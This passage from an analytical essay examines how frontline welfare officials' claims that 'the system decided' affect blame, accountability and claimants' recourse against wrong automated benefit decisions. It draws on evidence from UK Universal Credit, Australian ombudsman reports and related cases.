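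An official probably worries more about her manager's opinion than about that of strangers. Under the "public service bargain" that Schmitz and Bryson describe, she is safe if she accepts a wrong result from the software, but has to explain herself if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong. This gives her a good reason to follow the software even if the public would blame her equally either way.

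In a more useful experiment, researchers would play people a recorded call in which an official refuses a claim. They could vary whether she can override the software and whether the caller finds out. They could then ask claimants and managers separately whom they blame and whether they would do anything about it.

Recent research with public servants contains more about what they want than about who gets punished. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, wanted a human to stay accountable for decisions that involve AI. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary was about "something completely different". If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

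She would also have been the obvious person to blame. That would have been partly fair, because she could have read the summary. It would have been less fair if her employer had given her the tool to save time and then increased her caseload to match, so that nobody in her job could check everything.

### When no one has to answer

Sometimes blame does not reach anyone who could do something about the problem. The writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" when complaints go only to people who cannot affect the decision. An example would be a call centre whose staff can neither reopen a case nor pass a complaint on.

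In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person answers for the failure, while in an accountability sink nobody does. The two are easy to confuse at a counter, because the official in an accountability sink still faces a lot of anger. But the anger usually has no further effect. Neither she nor the person who made the decision has to justify it to anyone who could judge it.

One would expect an official in an accountability sink to say "The system decided, and I can't change it", and it would be true. When an official who could change the result says it out of laziness, there is no sink, because the complaint has reached somebody with the power to act. The Australian aged care scheme is not a complete sink either, because the department did change some decisions on review.

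Schmitz and Bryson blame design decisions for "ethics sinks", which are similar to moral crumple zones, and want people to see any institution that allows one as negligent. This seems right when an office has known about the sink for years, but it is harsher on a new office that has not yet noticed that messages to its complaints inbox aren't forwarded to anyone.

An accountability sink can turn into a moral crumple zone. As long as complaints go nowhere, no one in particular is blamed. But if a newspaper takes up a case and the minister needs a quick explanation, senior staff can say they never heard of the problem, and the easiest person to identify is the official named on the file. She is in a much better position if she kept a record of the complaints she passed on.

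### Does the term fit frontline officials?

Elish accepts that some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A New York Times headline attributed a fatal overdose to a "Computer Mistake". By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

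Most wrongful refusals are more like the Therac-25 accidents, in that they harm people one at a time and in private. The cause often comes to light months or years later, when a lawyer or an ombudsman examines the system. By then, the investigator usually criticises a department rather than a frontline official. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did so over unemployment payments and aged care, and the misconduct finding over Robodebt concerned a senior official.

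Robodebt also had fewer people close enough to the decisions to be blamed for them. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* notes that it sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an aged care assessor sits down with the client. Meeting the client is better for collecting facts, but it also gives the client a specific person to blame.

Among the benefit cases, the Serbian ministry's explanation of why Mirjana lost her assistance comes closest to a moral crumple zone. The ministry blamed a social worker's error rather than faulty data, a claim that is disputed. This explanation treats the technology as faultless and the human as the faulty part, much as Elish describes. Nothing in the case shows that the social worker suffered for it, but Elish writes mainly about how the public perceives blame and does not require that the person be punished.

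Few officials appear to have been punished, but that alone is weak evidence that they escape blame. Discipline is usually confidential, and claimants sue the agency, so a caseworker who lost her job over a software error might never appear in a judgment or an ombudsman's report. Counter staff have been blamed for software errors. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by its faulty Horizon accounting software, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. The case shows how far an organisation may go to defend its software against the people who use it. It is little guide to how often benefits officials are blamed for refusals, because the people who ran the branches did not decide claims and the Post Office accused them of taking money.

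"Moral crumple zone" is usually too strong a term for a benefits clerk who reads out a result she cannot change. Claimants get angry at her, but there is little evidence that she suffers the consequences. The term fits better where an official has to sign the decision and can override it in theory but has no time to check it, particularly in child protection, where a single failure can become national news. Before disciplining such an official, an employer should check whether the same error appears in the files of colleagues who used the same software.

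## What the practice does to accountability and recourse

Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a decision, and recourse means that the claimant can get it corrected. An official who says "the system decided" can damage both, even when that is true. The claimant can still blame the official, the computer or a minister, but without anyone having to explain or correct the decision.

### Bovens: who answers to whom

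Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, ombudsman or superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Someone other than the forum can impose these consequences. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone, but parliament can put pressure on a minister who ignores their findings. Publishing information is not enough to make an actor accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

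Suppose a woman asks why her housing payment has fallen, and the official says that the system decided. Software cannot be the actor in Bovens's model, since it owes nobody an explanation and no court can make it face consequences. If the official names no one else, there is no actor, and the rest of the model fails too. The woman can still ask questions about the decision, but only of an official who denies making it. Nobody has to justify the cut, so there is no justification to judge.

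She doesn't need to know who wrote the software, though. Bovens points out that courts and similar forums often treat the whole organisation as the actor, so they don't have to work out which official did what. "The department made this decision, and you can ask it to look again by 3 June" would be enough, even from an official who doesn't know how the calculation works. In Britain it would also be more accurate, because the law requires the Secretary of State to make social security decisions, as JUSTICE notes.

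The woman is a weak forum because she can question and judge the department but cannot impose consequences on it. She can take her case to a tribunal or an ombudsman, so the official's remark matters most if it persuades her not to.

### The notice

A woman lives with her young daughter, but her record also shows an adult son at the address. Under Universal Credit rules, he should contribute to the rent, so the software takes £70 a month off her housing payment.

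The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) has collected detailed evidence of what can happen next to someone in her position. Welfare rights advisers across the UK send cases to its Early Warning System. Its first *Computer says 'no!'* report, from May 2019, drew on 1,110 Universal Credit cases. One in five involved an administrative error by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that probably led to a wrong payment, according to the Barrow Cadbury Trust, which helps to fund the Early Warning System. *Universal Credit appeals blocked by 'error and failures', charity finds* (Eichler, 2019) describes the second report, which came two months later and drew on 1,600 cases. People seldom see an adviser about a correct payment, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong.

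CPAG's first report found that the monthly statement used the word "decision" only in a section at the end. The statement listed the rent and the housing payment without explaining the difference between them. It gave a one-month limit for requesting an explanation but none for requesting a mandatory reconsideration, the internal review claimants must normally go through before they can appeal. The usual limit for that is also a month. The statement implied that claimants needed new information or had to show that the DWP had overlooked something, whereas in law disagreeing is enough.

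A claimant who has read such a statement and is then told that the system worked out the amount may well conclude that there is nothing to challenge. According to CPAG's second report, an official told a claimant in September 2017 that the amount of her housing payment "was not a decision" and that the DWP therefore couldn't reconsider it. A claimant who believes this will probably miss the deadline for challenging the amount.

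The law offers some protection. The DWP can accept a late request up to 13 months after the decision if there is a good reason for the delay. In 2020 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, held that a claimant whose notice lacked the required information could appeal without an internal review. But people who don't know about the deadline are unlikely to know about the exceptions.

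The statement has since improved. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes 2023), a later CPAG study, reproduces one that gives a local limit on rents as the reason for a housing shortfall. Claimants still received other decisions as informal messages in their online journal, with no mention of a right to appeal.

### The reasons

If the woman phones to ask about the missing £70, the official may not know the answer. In 2019 CPAG found that helpline staff did not always have access to the full calculation. A grandmother who shared a fully occupied three-bedroom home with her daughter and grandchildren got a very low housing payment. It took her six months to get a breakdown, which showed that the DWP had wrongly deducted money for a spare bedroom and for another adult.

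A claimant can demand a written statement of reasons, but when an official says the system decided, the claimant has little cause to think such a statement exists. The DWP should provide the statement within 14 days if it can, but one man waited more than two months, until an adviser helped him complain.

A woman who isn't told the reason for a decision about her payment might write "my payment is too low" instead of "my son doesn't live here". British judges have held that claimants need only express their grievance and that officials should work out which decision it concerns. Even so, a reviewer who receives the vaguer complaint may check the arithmetic, find it correct and never ask about the son.

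Australian job seekers had a similar problem, according to *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on penalties for missing appointments or other required tasks. Services Australia officials had to record why they rejected a job seeker's excuse and what evidence they relied on, but the template letter cancelling the payment said only that the person had no reasonable excuse. A father who missed an appointment because his child was ill could not tell from the letter whether the official disbelieved him or thought somebody else could have looked after the child, and he would need a different argument in each case.

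The letter gave information about reviews in small print at the end. It also said it was a notice of a decision under social security law. This meant that recipients could challenge the decision at a tribunal, but the Ombudsman suspected the phrase would mean little to many of them. Officials were supposed to explain these rights by phone, but in one of the four recorded investigations his staff examined, the official did not mention them.

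### Correcting the record

An official may accept that a record is wrong and still insist that the payment must be based on it. One lone parent's employer reported her wages incorrectly, so the DWP based her payments on no earnings for two months and £8,000 in the third. She told the DWP her real hours and earnings. Her work coach, the official who dealt with her claim, blamed the employer and wrote that "we can only act on the reported figures".

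CPAG points out that the law lets the DWP depart from the tax authority's figures in certain circumstances. The DWP replied that claimants' payslips and bank statements were not always detailed enough. It said that a decision maker could use a claimant's own figures, but only after the separate process for disputing earnings data had finished and the employer had not responded. In one adviser's experience, this process took about three months. One claimant had been out of work for more than three months and had proof of it, but the DWP said it would not change his award until his former employer corrected the data. He ended up destitute and in hospital, where he told advisers that he would rather stay because it was warm and he got hot meals.

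Officials also steered people towards the wrong kind of correction. A *revision* replaces a mistaken decision from the date it took effect. A *supersession* usually changes the payment only from a later date, typically because the claimant's circumstances have changed, and does not imply the original decision was wrong. If the woman notices the deduction after six months, a revision should get her £420 in arrears. If an official tells her to report that her son has "moved out", she gets the right amount from then on but loses the £420.

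Her file will also show that her household changed, when the DWP had made a mistake. Anyone who later counts the department's errors will miss this one, and the software team will have no reason to investigate how the son got into her record. Following some of the advice CPAG collected would also have meant making a false statement. One victim of domestic violence received support for only half her rent because her former partner's name was still on the tenancy agreement. The DWP advised her to declare that she was the only named tenant.

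CPAG's explanation is that a change of circumstances was quicker to process, whereas staff had to recalculate past months by hand. CPAG's *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021) reports that the DWP had found practical solutions to some of the problems CPAG raised, including those with tenancies like hers, but not to others that seemed to need bigger changes to the computer system. In 2023 Mears and Howes found that frontline staff could apparently change a current award but still had to refer earlier months to a decision maker. An official who says "I can't change it" may therefore be right about last month's payment but wrong about this month's. The claimant needs to know that a decision maker can change last month's.

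### Internal review

Before 2013, claimants could take a Department for Work and Pensions decision straight to an independent tribunal. Most must now ask for a mandatory reconsideration first, so an official who blocks that request usually blocks the appeal as well.

CPAG's second report describes officials telling claimants that they were unlikely to win, that they had to produce more evidence first, or that they had used the wrong channel. The DWP's policy was to accept requests made by phone, post or in the online journal. When an adviser pointed this out, an official replied that "accepting a request and actually processing it are two very different things". The official said the instructions required a phone call but were too sensitive to quote.

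The DWP froze the journal, the usual means of contact, for people whose claims had been refused, so they could not use it to dispute the decision. The department told CPAG in 2022 that these claimants no longer had a case manager, so nobody would read their messages.

The DWP said that it did not intend to discourage challenges, and it changed its website to say that requests through the journal were valid. It also told JUSTICE that none of the problems CPAG had reported should be happening. That denial was harder to maintain once written instructions told officials to do something similar to what CPAG had reported. CPAG's *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024* (2024) quotes guidance on attendance allowance, a disability benefit for people over pension age. If a claimant asked for a reconsideration, officials were to phone first and explain the original decision. They then "should not be signposting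 the customer to a Mandatory Reconsideration", though they had to pass on the request if the claimant insisted.

Refusals continued after that. In the Upper Tribunal case *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), the DWP had declined to give a man a reconsideration notice about his housing costs because his challenge involved a "policy issue". A lower tribunal threw out his appeal because he had no notice. The Upper Tribunal ruled in his favour, holding that the DWP had in effect considered whether to revise the decision. CPAG supplies advisers with a template letter for this kind of refusal, and another, dated June 2026, for cases where the DWP will not make or communicate a decision about a change to an award (CPAG, 2026). The letters suggest that advisers still meet these problems, but they do not show how often.

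### Appeal and compensation

A tribunal is a forum in Bovens's full sense, since it can question the department, judge the decision and replace it. But in *After you've won*, Strode says advisers report delays before the DWP carries out tribunal decisions on Universal Credit. A tribunal also corrects only the case in front of it. If a design fault adds non-existent sons to a thousand households, one woman's successful appeal won't correct the other 999 cases unless somebody at the DWP looks for the cause.

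In Australia, lawyers advising the employment department, DEWR, on another matter came across a fault of that kind, which had led to the unlawful cancellation of 964 people's payments. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation totalling A$936,124.80 in 651 cases. With help from Services Australia, it had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each.

DEWR offered compensation only to people it judged would have kept their payments if officials had used their discretion lawfully. It said this was because the compensation scheme requires evidence of actual loss in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the cancellations were unlawful in any event and had immediately threatened people's ability to afford necessities. He also objected that DEWR was asking people to supply old information because of its own mistake, in some cases more than three years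 later. Only 54 of those without an offer had sent in more information. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim.

DEWR did not say in its first letter when the cancellation had happened, or in its final letter how much successful claimants would get. Many people would also have had trouble finding evidence in their files, because the notes that Services Australia received about job seekers' circumstances were often minimal and generic. An official who blames the system and writes nothing down may therefore deprive a claimant of evidence needed years later. Nobody told Mr D, whose visa the software wrongly cancelled, that he could apply for compensation.

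Accountability, by Bovens's definition, did eventually work in the Australian case. The Ombudsman questioned and criticised the department, the department accepted his recommendations, and the government announced A$44 million, largely for human decision makers, according to The Point (2026). But many of those affected had waited years for payment. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, objected that extra staff would not help people whose payments private job agencies suspend. About 2.7 million suspension notices go out each year.

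### Harm from the words and harm from the decision

The woman loses £70 a month because the automated decision relied on a wrong record. If an official tells her how to request a review and the DWP repays her after three months, she has temporarily gone without £210. If the official says that nothing can be done and she gives up, she loses £840 a year for as long as the record stays wrong. The official's words cause that difference only if she would otherwise have asked for a review, and not if, for example, she was too ill to ask anyway.

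Most of the evidence cannot separate these harms. Amnesty International's interviews in Serbia had no comparison group of people whose social workers had explained how to appeal. The Ombudsman showed that letters were inadequate and decisions often wrong, but did not measure how many people gave up because of what they read or heard. CPAG's 2019 cases sometimes quote an official's message and describe what happened afterwards, which establishes the order of events, but they also have no comparison group.

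The closest evidence on whether blaming the system deters challenges comes from two cases in CPAG's 2024 briefing. Advisers from the sight-loss charity RNIB had asked for reconsiderations on behalf of two people refused attendance allowance. A DWP decision maker phoned each of them. One decided there was no point in continuing. The call confused the other, and the DWP then treated her request as withdrawn. The advisers persisted, and both people won on appeal. The calls had nearly made two wrong decisions final. But the callers defended the decisions and, as far as CPAG reports, did not blame a computer. The cases show that an official can talk someone out of a good challenge, but not whether saying "the system decided" is especially effective at doing so.

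The Department for Work and Pensions could test whether claimants are less likely to challenge a wrong decision when officials attribute it to the system. Universal Credit journals preserve officials' messages, so researchers could take awards that later proved wrong and compare how many claimants asked for a review after different replies. Officials who explain appeal rights may also get easier cases, which could distort the comparison, so it would be better to assign standard replies at random.

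### The case for the automated office

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer automation. An official's remark does not abolish the right of appeal, and the Upper Tribunal has defended that right several times. In 2017 it rejected the argument of the Department for Work and Pensions that people could not appeal if the department had refused their late requests for reconsideration. That would have left them only judicial review, a more difficult kind of court challenge. The New Law Journal reports the tribunal's observation that nobody had managed to bring a judicial review in 1,544,805 reconsideration decisions.

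Digital records can also help people use their rights. An adviser told Mears and Howes that access to the whole history of a claim was a huge advantage, because he would once have had to formally request the file. Decision letters were unclear under the paper system too. Commissioners, the judges who then heard benefit appeals, had complained for years that the letters did not identify the legal basis for stopping a benefit.

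Written rules are easier to check than an official's impressions. CPAG used the published rules to set out a model calculation for a woman who paid £650 a month in rent. It deducted £78 for a limit on private rents and £72.16 for a contribution from her adult daughter, leaving £499.84. Anyone could check that sum, but the source code for Universal Credit is not public, as CPAG points out. Outsiders can therefore check individual results against the rules but cannot examine the software for unnoticed faults.

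The Ombudsman's own figures show that people can make poor decisions without software. Employment service providers, the organisations that DEWR pays to help people find work, decide whether a job seeker has a valid reason for missing a task. Services Australia investigated 18,170 serious failures that providers had reported between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected about 4,900 (27 percent) after talking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were medical problems and confusion about the requirements, which each accounted for 21 percent of the rejections. In another 7 percent, there had been no failure.

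Services Australia also carried out 3,820 assessments between July and September 2024 to see whether people could meet the requirements their providers had set, and found that 51 percent could not. In about 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed.

DEWR was supposed to hold the providers to account, but it sometimes had too little information to judge them. It then rated them "moderate", the same rating it gave providers that met its expectations. There were also signs of unequal treatment. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, but an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. The figures cannot show how much of this gap came from providers' judgements, from the requirements or from differences in people's circumstances.

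So replacing software with people would not by itself protect claimants. But the same figures support giving officials the power to correct decisions, because thousands of job seekers avoided a penalty by talking to somebody who could reject the provider's report. That protection was uneven, and in the examples the Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves. He also found that the demerits and capability assessments that led to penalties were not open to review.

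### Who appeals

A right of appeal protects only the people who use it. Between July 2018 and June 2023, 35 percent of people with a reconsideration decision about personal independence payment (PIP), a disability benefit, went on to appeal, according to the Child Poverty Action Group. In 2023, tribunals were overturning the original decision in 68 percent of the PIP appeals they heard.

Fewer people gave up than the 35 percent appeal rate suggests, because the DWP had already changed about 34 percent of decisions at reconsideration, and most of those people had less reason to appeal. If 34 of every 100 people got a changed decision and none of them appealed, then 35 of the other 66 appealed and 31 let the refusal stand. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 68 percent success rate may not apply to those 31. But if even a quarter of them would have won, about eight in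 every 100 people who asked for a reconsideration wrongly went without money.

PIP depends heavily on human assessment, so it is an imperfect guide to automated benefits. For Universal Credit, CPAG reported in 2019 that 63 percent of appeals had succeeded. But JUSTICE found that the DWP published no figures on reconsiderations, so outsiders could not work out how many people gave up between the first refusal and the tribunal. Such figures would also leave out people who never ask for a reconsideration, who are the most likely to have given up after talking to a frontline official.

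The statistics also provide little information about who appeals. CPAG's cases came from welfare rights advisers, so they offer little evidence about claimants who never saw one. But both attendance allowance claimants seem to have reached a tribunal only because an adviser persisted. CPAG says that most claimants have no specialist adviser and that there is no legal aid for early advice on benefits. Many of them may speak to nobody before the deadline except the official who says "the system decided".
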